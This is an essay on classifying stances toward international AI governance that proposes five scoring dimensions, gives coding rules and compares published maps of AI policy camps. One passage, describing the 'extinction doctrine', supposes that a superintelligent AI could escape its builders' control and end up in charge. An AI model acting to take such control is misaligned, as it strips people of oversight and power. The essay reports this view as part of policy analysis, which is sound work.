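# Dimensions for classifying stances on international AI governance

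## Stances on international AI governance and the single spectrum

International AI governance is the set of arrangements that governments, companies and international organisations use to try to steer artificial intelligence across national borders. The lightest arrangements produce only shared knowledge, such as a scientific assessment that every government can read. Technical standards and statements of principle go further but are not legally binding. Treaties bind the states that join them. Some people also want joint institutions with the power to inspect AI developers or to build advanced systems themselves. Much of the debate is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

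The actors who take stances on international AI governance are people, firms and governments. An actor's stance is what it wants done about AI across borders at a given date, and both its words and its actions are evidence of that stance. Actors disagree about whether common rules are necessary. Those who think they are still have to decide who writes the rules, whom the rules cover, how to check compliance and what happens to a state that cheats. The most demanding position is to support binding limits, meaning internationally agreed legal restrictions on frontier AI.

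Two speeches by the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, show the range of proposals for international AI governance. On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, he urged member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, put independent oversight in place, and be more open about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A day later he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common methods of verifying risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) adds that he repeated his call for a legally binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Participants in Barbados also asked for regional pools of the chips that run AI models, so that poorer countries could have a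 basic level of computing power. A government could easily support incident reporting but oppose a weapons treaty, or want the chips and care little about either.

Others prefer to leave most AI governance to the companies. In September 2026, several chief executives met President Trump and signed an agreement that relies largely on the industry to regulate itself (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026).

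### The summits and the UN bodies

Governments have argued about these questions in two main settings since 2023. One is a series of AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and continued in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and India in 2026. The next is in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). A summit usually ends with a non-binding declaration that governments can choose to sign. The United States joined the Bletchley Declaration but declined to sign the Paris one.

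The other setting is the United Nations. Laura Caroli and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies trace the history in *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. In September 2024, a UN advisory body proposed a scientific panel and a recurring policy dialogue, and member states committed to both the same month. Spain and Costa Rica then led the negotiations on the details, and the UN General Assembly adopted the result without a vote on 26 August 2025.

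The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. They write one summary report a year, which the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can present evidence to governments but not tell them how to act on it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments and other interested parties, lasting at most two days a year. Its agenda includes safe AI systems, human rights, gaps in capacity and the development of open models. Neither body can make rules or deal with military AI. The closest either body comes to a scheduled decision is in 2027, when the co-chairs of the second Dialogue are to consult governments on "common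 understandings" about priorities.

The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, as quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The first Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. It drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé.

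Governments disagreed even about bodies this weak. The day before the UN launched the Dialogue in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI in the Security Council and called existential risk an "ideological fixation". China backed a global framework. CSIS attributes that mainly to a wish to blunt American leadership and gain influence, and does not include fear of catastrophe in its explanation. Many developing countries insisted that states had the right to shape the panel, while many Western governments wanted independent experts to run it. Governments also disagreed about who else should take part. Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reports that the Swiss minister Albert Rösti, speaking for about forty countries at the first Dialogue, asked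 for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process. Kratsios tied his refusal to a low opinion of the danger, but the disputes over experts and participation have little to do with how dangerous anyone thinks AI is.

### Where "doomer" and "accelerationist" came from

Commentators, especially American ones, often place everyone in the AI debate on a single spectrum. It runs from "doomers", who believe that AI may destroy humanity and want to stop it, to "accelerationists", who want to build it as fast as possible.

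The terms "doomer" and "accelerationism" both predate the dispute over AI. "Doomer" was internet slang for someone with a bleak view of global problems such as ecological collapse or peak oil. "Accelerationism" comes from critical theory, where the British theorist Benjamin Noys coined it for the idea of pushing the processes of capitalism further to transform society. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a more recent offshoot whose earliest known trace is a newsletter that four pseudonymous authors published in May 2022. Its supporters want unrestricted AI development, and its name plays on effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which worry about AI had become common. They began calling their opponents "doomers" and "decels", so the label for one end of the spectrum came from its critics.

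The debate reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter warned of an "out-of-control race", as quoted in Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Within days, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Time* that the danger might require destroying a rogue data centre by airstrike. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had not signed the letter. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023). No pause followed, and Max Tegmark, who organised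 the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that executives were stuck in a "race to the bottom".

The other camp got its best-known text that October, when the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". On 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit that owned OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. According to The Independent, a young entrepreneur, Christian Lewis, wrote on X eight hours after the dismissal that "We really are at war now" and blamed the doomers. Ethan Zuckerman, writing in Prospect in January 2024, also presented the affair as an apparent contest between the two schools. That reading deserves some caution, because *The ideologies fighting for the soul (and future) of AI* describes it as one of several narratives that circulated while nobody outside knew why the board had acted. By then the two labels were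 established anyway, and Kaste (2025) used "AI Doomers" in a report for the American broadcaster NPR with very little explanation.

### What the line gets right

A single spectrum is easy to remember and suits a dispute in which each camp defines itself against the other. It also has some predictive value, at least in the United States. Eric Levitz's *The AI industry's civil war* (Vox, 2026) places the leading AI companies along a continuum, with Anthropic nearer the cautious end and OpenAI, Meta and Google leaning towards the accelerationist end. Anthropic helped write and has defended New York and California laws that impose safety duties on AI developers, while accelerationists want a light federal law that would override them. Political spending divides the same way. Accelerationists, including leading OpenAI investors, put $100 million into Leading the Future, a campaign group that backs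 candidates who support the override, and Anthropic put $20 million into a rival group.

In early 2026, a reader could have guessed which side a company would take on state law from its position on the spectrum alone. A single spectrum is enough to describe these disputes because they offer only two options, more domestic regulation or less. International questions offer more than two. A company that wants safety laws in California may or may not want the UN to have a say in what it builds.

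People objected to the single spectrum almost as soon as it appeared. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) divides the debate into three camps, one of which is alarmed mainly by what chatbots and deepfakes are doing now. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas describe how AI ethics researchers attacked the pause letter for dwelling on speculative risks while the industry was already causing harm. These critics don't fit naturally on the spectrum because they share accelerationists' doubts about doom but still want to restrain the companies. More recently, McQue's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) guided NPR's audience through a range of competing voices rather than two sides.

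Adding a third or fourth camp helps only a little, because each pole of the spectrum combines a belief about AI with a policy demand. Vox defines doomers as people who think extinction is all but certain unless somebody radically constrains AI, and accelerationists as people who want AI to develop quickly, think the safety concerns are overhyped and dislike government meddling. The spectrum has no place for someone who holds either pole's belief without its demand.

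### Two actors who fear the same thing

Take two actors, A and B, with identical beliefs about danger. Both put the chance of catastrophe at 60% if the present competition between countries simply continues. Both think that a treaty limiting frontier AI would bring it down to 10% if every party kept it. A treaty that a rival secretly broke would leave the chance at 70%, they agree, because the cheat would reach the most dangerous systems first and with the least care. And both reckon that if their own country raced ahead and spent part of its lead on safety, the chance would be 40%. (The figures are invented.)

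They differ only about p, the probability that states would keep the treaty. The chance of catastrophe with a treaty, in per cent, is

10p + 70(1 − p) = 70 − 60p

which is lower than the 40% of the national race whenever p is greater than one half. A thinks p is 0.8, arrives at 22% and campaigns for the treaty. B thinks p is 0.2, arrives at 58% and lobbies for the race.

B is hard to place on the single spectrum. If the spectrum ranks people by how much they fear AI, B sits beside A among the doomers, and a reader would expect B to support the treaty that B opposes. If it ranks them by how fast they want AI to advance, B joins the accelerationists, who think B's fears are science fiction. Averaging the two positions would put B in the middle, among people with moderate views on both questions, even though B is moderate on neither.

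B might also hold the same policy for a different reason. Suppose B agrees that states would probably keep the treaty, but will not accept any authority above its own government. Different evidence would then change B's mind. A reliable way of detecting secret training runs could persuade B if it doubted that states would comply, but not if it rejected outside authority. Predicting which governments or firms might come to support an agreement therefore requires knowing the reasons for their current policies.

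Real disputes also don't fit on a single spectrum. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes technology leaders pressing rival plans on Washington. They all say they want safety, but they disagree about whether it comes from spreading powerful AI or containing it. Supporters of e/acc mostly consider the risk of extinction negligible, but many add that if it were real, competing firms would handle it better than governments. The second claim is about who should be in charge, and a person could hold it however much they fear extinction.

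Stances are therefore easier to describe on several dimensions, or axes. A dimension is one question on which stances differ and on which a coder can score an actor without looking at its other scores. Five of them cover most of the ground:

- Perceived catastrophic risk is how likely an actor thinks it is that AI will cause mass death or a permanent loss of human control.
- Perceived feasibility is how likely an actor thinks it is that states could reach, verify and keep an agreement on AI, which is where A and B part.
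- Locus of control is whom an actor wants to build and to oversee frontier AI: firms, a national government, allied states, an international body, many dispersed holders, or nobody.
- Openness is how far an actor wants developers to release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.
- Sovereignty against cosmopolitanism is whether an actor thinks that each state should decide for itself, or that the equal interests of all people can justify an authority above the state.

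An actor's profile consists of its scores on the five dimensions, with dates and sources. The list excludes support for binding limits because the five dimensions should help predict that support, and including it would make the prediction circular. Left-right ideology could be added as a sixth dimension, but only if it predicts something that the other five do not.

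## Deciding what to classify, and on what scale

A coder has to decide what the scores are for before scoring anyone. In *Putting Typologies to Work*, the political scientists Collier, LaPorte and Seawright (2012) defend sorting cases into types against colleagues who think only finer numerical measurement is respectable. They judge distinctions mainly by whether these serve the researcher's goals.

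Someone who only wants to describe the AI debate needs dimensions that capture the reasons people give, even those that never change a policy. An organiser looking for coalition partners needs to know what each partner would refuse to sign, but can often ignore their reasons. For example, a government that fears that AI could cause human extinction could negotiate a global framework with China even if Beijing wants one mainly to weaken American leadership.

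Predicting what a state or company will do takes more information than its profile on the five dimensions. Reasons matter again, because a state that joined a treaty to restrain a rival may leave once the treaty stops doing so. Financial interests also matter, and none of the dimensions records them. Rozen (2026), in *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing very large public offerings, and that federal requirements could hurt the industry's profits.

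Collier and colleagues also warn against confusing description with explanation. In a descriptive typology the categories are kinds of case, while in an explanatory typology they are outcomes and the dimensions are the proposed causes. The single spectrum mixes the two by putting beliefs and policy demands on one line. Coders who use the five dimensions record support for binding limits separately, as an outcome.

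The choice of dimensions is partly a value judgement. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that scores AI policy texts on five attributes, including national security and antitrust. Carvão's earlier work had identified ten, but the team dropped five, including international collaboration, to keep the project manageable. The tool suits a legislator comparing American bills, but it would be little help in distinguishing supporters of an AI treaty from opponents.

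### One OpenAI or several

A coder can score a person, an organisation, a document, a proposal or a vote. Carvão and colleagues score documents, which anyone can check, but their tool measures how much a text emphasises a topic. A text with many authors may also match the views of none of them. Supporters of a proposal can have incompatible reasons for backing it. A vote is public and dated, but it records a response to somebody else's wording, and some decisions, like the one on the UN's AI panel, involve no vote. It is better to profile people and organisations, and to treat documents, proposals and votes as evidence about them.

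Organisations are still awkward units to classify, as OpenAI showed in 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a campaign group that backs a light federal law. Rozen quotes the group as opposing rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Fearn (2026) reports that seven current employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a rival group that favours tighter safety rules. OpenAI itself took neither side, saying in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had given nothing to such groups and that none of them spoke for it.

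Investors form another camp. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders together gave Leading the Future $50 million. The firm has a stake in OpenAI, but another group it backs opposed safety bills in Illinois and New York that OpenAI supports, as Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* points out.

Some company leaders and staff are on the same side of this division. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. The pseudonymous user akrolsmir (2026), who copied the list on 28 July, counted 1,134 signatories, 330 of them from OpenAI.

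A single score for "OpenAI" would have to ignore most of these people or average their positions. If a coder gave Brockman's donation a 0 for willingness to restrict AI and the letter's signatories a 4, the average of 2 would describe neither. Some companies are easier to treat as one unit. For example, *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that Anthropic's employees and executives donated to the same side.

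The donations concern American elections and domestic law, so they are weak evidence of what Brockman or the employees want from other countries. The 330 signatories chose to sign, so they may not be typical of the staff. There is also a dispute about how separate the company is from its president's politics. Transformer quotes the head of a Leading the Future affiliate naming OpenAI as one of four funders, but OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny the claim.

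Coders should score an organisation only on what it publishes in its own name or says through someone authorised to speak for it. Leaders, groups of employees and investors get their own entries, and coders should never use evidence from one entry to fill a gap in another.

Every entry also needs a date, because stances can change quickly. Within a few weeks in spring 2026, OpenAI dropped its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability and endorsed a much stricter one. Later in the year, the Brockmans backed out of giving a second $25 million, according to a New York Times report that Rozen cites. Lovely (2026) credits staff pressure in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*.

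### Tests of a good dimension

A dimension is useful only if actors differ on it. Collier and colleagues give an example from research on democracy. The political scientist Robert Dahl classified regimes partly by how many people could take part in politics, which for most of history depended on who could vote. Two later scholars, using data for 1985, dropped that dimension because almost every country had universal suffrage by then. Researchers restored it in 2008, when they had a finer measure. "Supports AI safety" has the same problem, because the technology leaders with rival plans for Washington all say they want safety. A finer question, such as who should have the power to stop a training run, would separate them.

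A coder must also be able to observe the dimension. A chief executive's private fear of AI might predict a great deal, but outsiders can observe only the executive's words and actions. Each score must therefore be based on a text or an act that another person can look up.

Two dimensions shouldn't measure the same thing. One can check this by looking for actors who score high on one and low on the other. Perceived risk and perceived feasibility pass this check, since the invented actors A and B agree about the danger but disagree about whether states would keep a treaty. Two dimensions may be distinct even if they are correlated among today's actors.

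The experts whom Carvão and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether overlap between attributes is a flaw. Some wanted less of it, for example between safety and national security, while others thought it usefully showed where a policy served several goals. The team kept the overlap, which makes sense for describing a bill, but a prediction that uses overlapping attributes counts the same evidence twice.

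The opposite mistake is to treat two questions as one. The economist Albert Hirschman described three responses to an organisation in decline: exit, voice and loyalty. But a member can protest whether they leave or stay, so Collier and colleagues split the scheme into two dimensions, leaving or staying and speaking up or keeping quiet. Locus of control needs a similar split, because an actor may want firms to build frontier AI and a government to oversee it. Coders should record separate answers for building and overseeing.

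Finally, a dimension should help to predict something. The test is whether a forecast of, say, support for binding limits gets better when the dimension is added to the others. This is hard to establish with few cases. Collier and colleagues describe a study of strikes in eleven industrial countries whose author, Douglas Hibbs, found his variables so closely correlated that he could not separate their effects, and turned to a simple two-by-two table. Only a handful of firms and governments matter at the frontier of AI. With four dimensions scored from 0 to 4 and six possible answers to each of the two questions about control, the number of possible profiles is

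5⁴ × 6 × 6 = 22,500

so nearly all of them will be empty. Each extra dimension scored from 0 to 4 multiplies the total by five, which is a good reason to add one only when it clearly improves the forecasts.

### Circular scores

Suppose a coder wants to know whether attachment to sovereignty explains why governments oppose an AI treaty. Ten governments support the treaty and ten oppose it. The coder reads their speeches about it, scores the opponents low on cosmopolitanism and the supporters high, and finds that the scores predict all twenty positions. The result is worthless because the coder used the same speeches to measure both the supposed cause and its effect.

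Clinton (2007), in *Lawmaking and Roll Calls*, describes a related problem in research on legislatures. Many scholars test theories of lawmaking with measures built from recorded votes, even though the lawmaking process itself helps produce those votes. Clinton warns that this can lead to wrong conclusions.

A coder who wants to use an actor's attitude to sovereignty to explain its position on AI rules needs to score that attitude from the actor's general principles or from other policy fields, such as its attitude to international courts or weapons inspectors. For example, Michael Kratsios's speech in the Security Council rejecting "global governance" of AI is evidence of the American position on AI rules, so the coder needs separate evidence of the American attitude to outside authority to explain that position.

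Independent scores will usually look less impressive. They might predict fourteen of the twenty positions, where guessing would get about ten. But because the predictions could have failed, the fourteen correct ones are some evidence that the scores are informative. The wrong predictions are useful too. A government that admits chemical weapons inspectors but refuses AI inspectors must have some reason beyond its general view of sovereignty.

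Other dimensions can become circular in the same way. Coders should score perceived feasibility from what an actor believes about verification and cheating, not from whether it supports a treaty. A call for a pause is poor evidence of perceived risk for the same reason. Openness is the most awkward case because one possible binding limit is a ban on releasing the weights of powerful models, and an actor's view of that ban is part of the outcome.

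### Scores, categories and missing positions

Four of the five dimensions use scores from 0 to 4. Depending on the dimension, a 4 means the greatest perceived risk, the most confidence in cooperation, the most support for open models or the most cosmopolitan view. A written description, called an anchor, defines each score so that a second coder can reach the same result.

The scores show only order, so the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 1 to 2. Medians are safe to use, but averages and distances between profiles assume equal steps, and anyone who calculates them should state that assumption. Adding the dimensions into one total would also require weights. In the safety rubric of Carvão and colleagues, testing counts for 25% and whistleblower protection for 10%, and the experts they interviewed found such weights too abstract to criticise. Keeping a separate score for each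 dimension is simpler.

Locus of control has categories instead of scores because its answers have no natural order. If a coder numbered a national government 2, allied states 3 and an international body 4, averaging a nationalist's score with an internationalist's would give 3, an alliance that neither wants.

The lowest category on a scale needs to be defined as carefully as the highest. Collier and colleagues cite a measure of support for government whose lowest category was "disaffection", which could mean either a lack of support or active opposition. The anchors below, for support for binding limits, distinguish between the two.

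| Score | What earns it |
|---|---|
| 0 | Opposes internationally agreed legal restrictions on frontier AI |
| 1 | Favours international cooperation, such as common standards, but asks for no legal restrictions |
| 2 | Wants states to develop the means to restrict frontier AI, without committing to binding rules |
| 3 | Supports binding limits if stated conditions are met |
| 4 | Supports binding limits now |
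| No position found | The coder searched and found nothing on international arrangements for frontier AI |

OpenAI's position in June 2026, as a sample entry, scores a 1. In its public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) supported a leading role for the US government in setting common international standards. It also suggested that policymakers begin considering more ambitious ideas, including "international governance bodies" to help coordinate on frontier risks and security incidents. It neither asked for nor opposed binding international limits.

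| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Actor | OpenAI, as an organisation |
| Question | Support for binding limits |
| Score | 1 |
| Date | 3 June 2026 |
| Source | OpenAI's public policy agenda |
| Confidence | Medium |

Confidence is high when an actor's own words plainly match one anchor, medium when the coder has to interpret them, and low when the evidence is indirect or second-hand. It is only medium here because "begin considering" is a loose commitment and OpenAI states that its list of priorities is not exhaustive, so its silence on binding limits is hard to interpret.

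OpenAI's position may have moved within eight weeks. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools to slow AI development across countries, which fits a score of 2. On 29 July, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording and that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A coder could add a second entry for OpenAI with a score of 2 and low confidence, since helping to word a letter commits a company to less than signing it. The June entry stays in the record. Judging whether a company acts on such statements requires separate evidence of what it does.

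"No position found" is different from a score of 2, which requires a statement that fits the anchor. It means only that the coder found nothing, and the entry should list where and when the coder looked. Suppose four governments out of ten score 4 on binding limits and the other six have no known position. Scoring the six as 2s would give a median of 2 and make the group look lukewarm, while leaving them out would give a median of 4 and make it look united. The evidence shows only that between 40% and 100% of the governments want binding limits now. The gaps are also unlikely to be random, because governments and firms have most reason to keep quiet when taking a position would hurt them.

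## Published maps of AI policy camps

Several writers have already sorted the AI debate into camps, which can save a reader the time of scoring actors one by one. A newcomer can use these maps to learn quickly who tends to work with whom and what people mean by the words they use. But most of the maps cover American politics or competing predictions about the technology, so a reader learns little about treaties from them. Readers choosing a map will want to know who drew it and why, what question separates its categories, and whether people in the same category want the same thing from other countries.

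### Six factions in American politics

The most up-to-date map is *The AI factions* (2026), an online guide by Kate Gage, who runs the Higher Ground Institute in the United States. It describes what six groups believe, who funds them and where they are divided. Gage updated it on 6 November 2026, three days after the midterm elections.

- The Tech Right expects AI to bring abundance, thinks that regulation protects established companies and helps China, and wants one federal law to override the states.
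- AI Safety fears that advanced AI could be catastrophic and wants binding rules for the leading developers.
- AI Ethics is concerned with bias and discrimination.
- AI Populists think that the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself.
- MAGA Populists are Trump supporters who distrust the big technology companies and have turned against data centres.
- Pragmatists influence the text of bills but stay out of election campaigns.

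In an earlier edition, *AI Factions*, Gage argued that the question "what is AI?" defines five of the factions, while "who has power?" defines the AI Populists. She says the Populists believe that most people are open to AI but not to the oligarchy, corruption and climate damage that come with it. In her account, they see surveillance and job losses both as real harms and as a way to recruit people to wider demands about wealth and power.

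Gage's two questions are useful, but they don't divide the factions as neatly as she suggests. They work better as two dimensions, because every faction has some answer to both. The Tech Right sees AI as a source of abundance and wants companies to have power over it, under one light federal law. MAGA Populists seem to care at least as much about the power of technology companies as about the nature of AI. The first question (what AI is) is close to perceived catastrophic risk, although it also covers hopes for AI, and the second (who should have power over it) is close to locus of control.

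The earlier edition also has a glossary showing that factions use the same terms differently, which should make coders wary of scoring texts by keyword. "Safety" means preventing extinction to one faction, preventing discrimination to another and protecting children to a third, while the Tech Right sees it as an excuse for rules that favour big companies. "Democratize AI" can mean releasing open models with little regulation or putting AI under public ownership.

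Gage's six categories also separate groups that a two-way division combines. The news site Transformer sorts campaign groups into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety". Its "pro-safety" label covers both a network funded by Anthropic and Guardrails Alliance, which wants to make AI money "politically toxic". These two may support the same bill but disagree about whether an AI company can be a legitimate ally.

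The guide is less useful for international questions. The disputes Gage follows most closely are over state laws and data centres, and China appears mainly as a reason the Tech Right gives for avoiding regulation. She does report a split within AI Safety that matters a great deal for treaties, although a senator counting votes for a safety bill could ignore it. On one side are Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to stop anyone from developing superintelligent AI. On the other are Anthropic, which builds frontier AI, and Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder.

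### Three predictions about advanced AI

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* sorts experts by what they expect AI to do. Amadori, Behrens and two colleagues presented the paper at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Two of the four work at ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and the other two work at Conjecture, an AI company in London.

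Two questions are enough to separate the doctrines. One is whether developers will soon build artificial superintelligence (AI that surpasses the best human minds in every field) that would overturn the existing political and economic order. People who answer no hold the replacement doctrine. They expect AI to take over some or most of the tasks humans now do, but expect separate states and a recognisable economy to survive.

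The other question is whether the people who build superintelligence could control it. Those who think so belong to the dominance doctrine. They argue that AI will eventually do most AI research, so even a small lead will grow until nobody can catch up. The leader could then develop weapons and cyberattacks that disable any opponent with little damage to itself. Those who think nobody could control superintelligence belong to the extinction doctrine. They agree with much of the argument about speed and power but expect the AI, not its owner, to end up in charge.

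The paper deals with international relations more directly than Gage does. A government that holds the dominance doctrine might take extreme measures to stop a rival's AI programme, while one that holds the replacement doctrine would consider those measures unnecessary and provocative. The two could come into conflict even if each acted sensibly given its own predictions.

People who share a doctrine can still want different things from other countries. Some proponents of the dominance doctrine oppose limits now but favour them later, because they hope a coalition of democracies will win the race and use its lead to press everyone else into a non-proliferation agreement. The invented actors A and B fear the same catastrophe, but A wants a treaty and B wants to win the race. The replacement doctrine covers an even wider range of views. It includes Marc Andreessen, who expects enormous growth,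 as well as people who fear mass unemployment or expect fake videos and manipulation to damage democracy. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing about someone's views on international rules from their belonging to it.

Amadori and colleagues cite about a hundred sources, many of them the experts' own essays and interviews. They don't explain how they selected the experts or how many hold each doctrine, so the paper shows that the three doctrines exist but not that they are the main ones. They admit that many experts hedge. Some expect the first developer to keep control of superintelligence but still give catastrophe a significant probability, while Yudkowsky fits clearly into one category.

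### Three visions of the future

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compare the futures that different groups imagine. They borrow Sheila Jasanoff's idea of a "sociotechnical imaginary", a widely shared vision of a desirable future that science and technology would help bring about. They examine one text for each of three groups: MIRI's *The Problem* for people worried about existential risk, Andreessen's manifesto for accelerationists, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) for critical scholars, who study the harm that AI already does.

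They put four sets of questions to each text. The table condenses their findings.

| Subject | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The future | Superintelligent AI destroys humanity unless governments act | Growth and abundance with no fixed limit | Technology serves marginalised communities, which can refuse it |
| Social order | Whoever controls AI gains power briefly, then everyone loses | Entrepreneurs drive progress and regulators obstruct it | Communities share decisions, credit and resources |
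| Science and technology | A process that could escape human control | The answer to every material problem | A political activity that should follow community needs |
| Human agency | Only drastic global action can avert disaster | Markets bring progress if governments stay out of the way | Inequality continues unless communities organise against it |

Oldenburg and Papyshev call these four subjects dimensions but don't score them. They chose the three groups beforehand, by attitude to risk, then described how the groups differ. Their method can't reveal a fourth group or show whether the four subjects vary independently.

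Their main finding is that all three texts are deterministic, meaning that each presents one future as more or less inevitable unless people adopt the writer's remedy. This can mislead anyone scoring perceived feasibility. MIRI presents worldwide cooperation as the only way to survive, but a person can believe that and still think cooperation is unlikely.

Only MIRI's position on international rules is clear from the comparison. It wants a coordinated international response, including a global "off switch", that either halts AI development or strictly regulates it. Accelerationists treat regulation as a threat to innovation and to their country's lead. DAIR wants affected communities to have authority over technology, which is compatible with supporting a treaty, opposing one or having no view.

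One text per group is little evidence, and the texts have different purposes. DAIR's is largely about how to conduct research and pay the people who take part, so if it omits a policy question, that reveals less about the group's stance than the same omission from a political manifesto would. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe their work as a snapshot and leave a full taxonomy to others. They find similar ideas in the AI policies of several governments, but can't say whether the ideas got there through lobbying, the media or some other route.

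### Shorter guides

Some older maps are now mainly of historical interest. In a 2023 post on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders described three factions: doomsayers; reformers, who are alarmed by present harms; and warriors, who talk about AI in terms of national security and competition with China. They openly agreed with the reformers and told the warriors that AI research is too international for any country to monopolise. By March 2026 they were dividing people differently. In *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026), they wrote that President Trump's order against state AI laws had clarified where America's electoral factions stood.

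Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* grew out of a talk for journalists new to the subject. He counts a group as a tribe only if its members share beliefs about AI, feel some camaraderie and have common infrastructure such as events, funders or online forums. He finds four tribes in recent American politics: AI safety, an ethics and bias camp that has merged into a wider left-leaning opposition to AI, the Tech Right and Trump's populist base. He thinks the Tech Right has largely absorbed the effective accelerationist movement. His history also shows that maps need dates because people change their positions. Yudkowsky wanted to reach superhuman intelligence as fast as possible around 1998 and now wants to stop its development.

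Justen leaves out "China hawks" because nearly everyone in Washington says they want to beat China. Safety advocates cite that goal to argue for strict limits on chip exports, while the Tech Right cites it to argue for selling chips abroad so that other countries depend on American technology. Leaving the label out makes sense in a guide to communities, but a reader interested in treaties needs to know what each group would do about China.

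Other writers classify the questions in dispute instead of the people. In Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument*, quoted in New Savanna's *Five core issues underlying AI debates, a useful classification* (2026), Alex Chalmers proposes that people disagree about what a mind is, how knowledge grows, how societies should act under uncertainty, whether intelligence brings values with it and whether markets can absorb technological shocks. These disagreements may explain why two people have different views about catastrophe, but they are less likely to explain why two governments that agree about catastrophe disagree about inspections.

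The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) is the simplest map and the one that deals most directly with international rules. It contrasts two narratives. In one, countries must slow AI down and act together to keep it under control. In the other, the United States is in a race with China and must not let safety rules get in the way. The essay calls the two incompatible and describes it as odd that many of the big players believe both. The policies do conflict, but someone like B can hold the beliefs behind both without contradiction.

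### Comparing the maps

| Map | What separates the categories | Categories | Evidence | International rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gage | Beliefs and role in US politics | Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists, Pragmatists | Campaign finance records, election results, press reports | Main disputes are domestic |
| Amadori and colleagues | Predicted effects of AI | Dominance, extinction, replacement | Expert statements, with no stated rule for selecting them | Conflicting doctrines could lead states into conflict |
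| Oldenburg and Papyshev | Attitude to risk | Existential risk, accelerationist, critical | One text per group | Clear only for MIRI |
| Schneier on Security | Main concern | Doomsayers, reformers, warriors | The authors' reading of public statements | Warriors stress rivalry with China |
| Justen | Shared beliefs and community ties | AI safety, ethics and bias, Tech Right, Trump's base | History of people and organisations | Leaves out China hawks |
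| Cosmos Institute | Philosophical questions | Five questions, no camps | Published arguments | No question about cooperation between states |
| Internet Governance Project | Global action or national race | Two narratives | Policy debate up to July 2026 | The main subject |

Gage's guide is best for someone who wants to pass or block an American law. The three doctrines are better for understanding why a defence ministry and a trade ministry might misunderstand each other about AI. Oldenburg and Papyshev are most helpful to someone reading a manifesto, because they point out what the writer presents as inevitable.

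No map in the table sorts people by whether they think states would keep an agreement. A and B would probably both fall in Gage's AI Safety faction and under the extinction doctrine. Predicting support for binding limits therefore requires adding perceived feasibility to any of these maps.

Most of the maps describe Americans. Even Oldenburg and Papyshev, who work in Copenhagen and Hong Kong, chose three texts by American authors and organisations. The categories are little help in understanding the arguments at the UN over who should run the scientific panel. A government that mostly wants access to chips has no obvious place on any of the maps.

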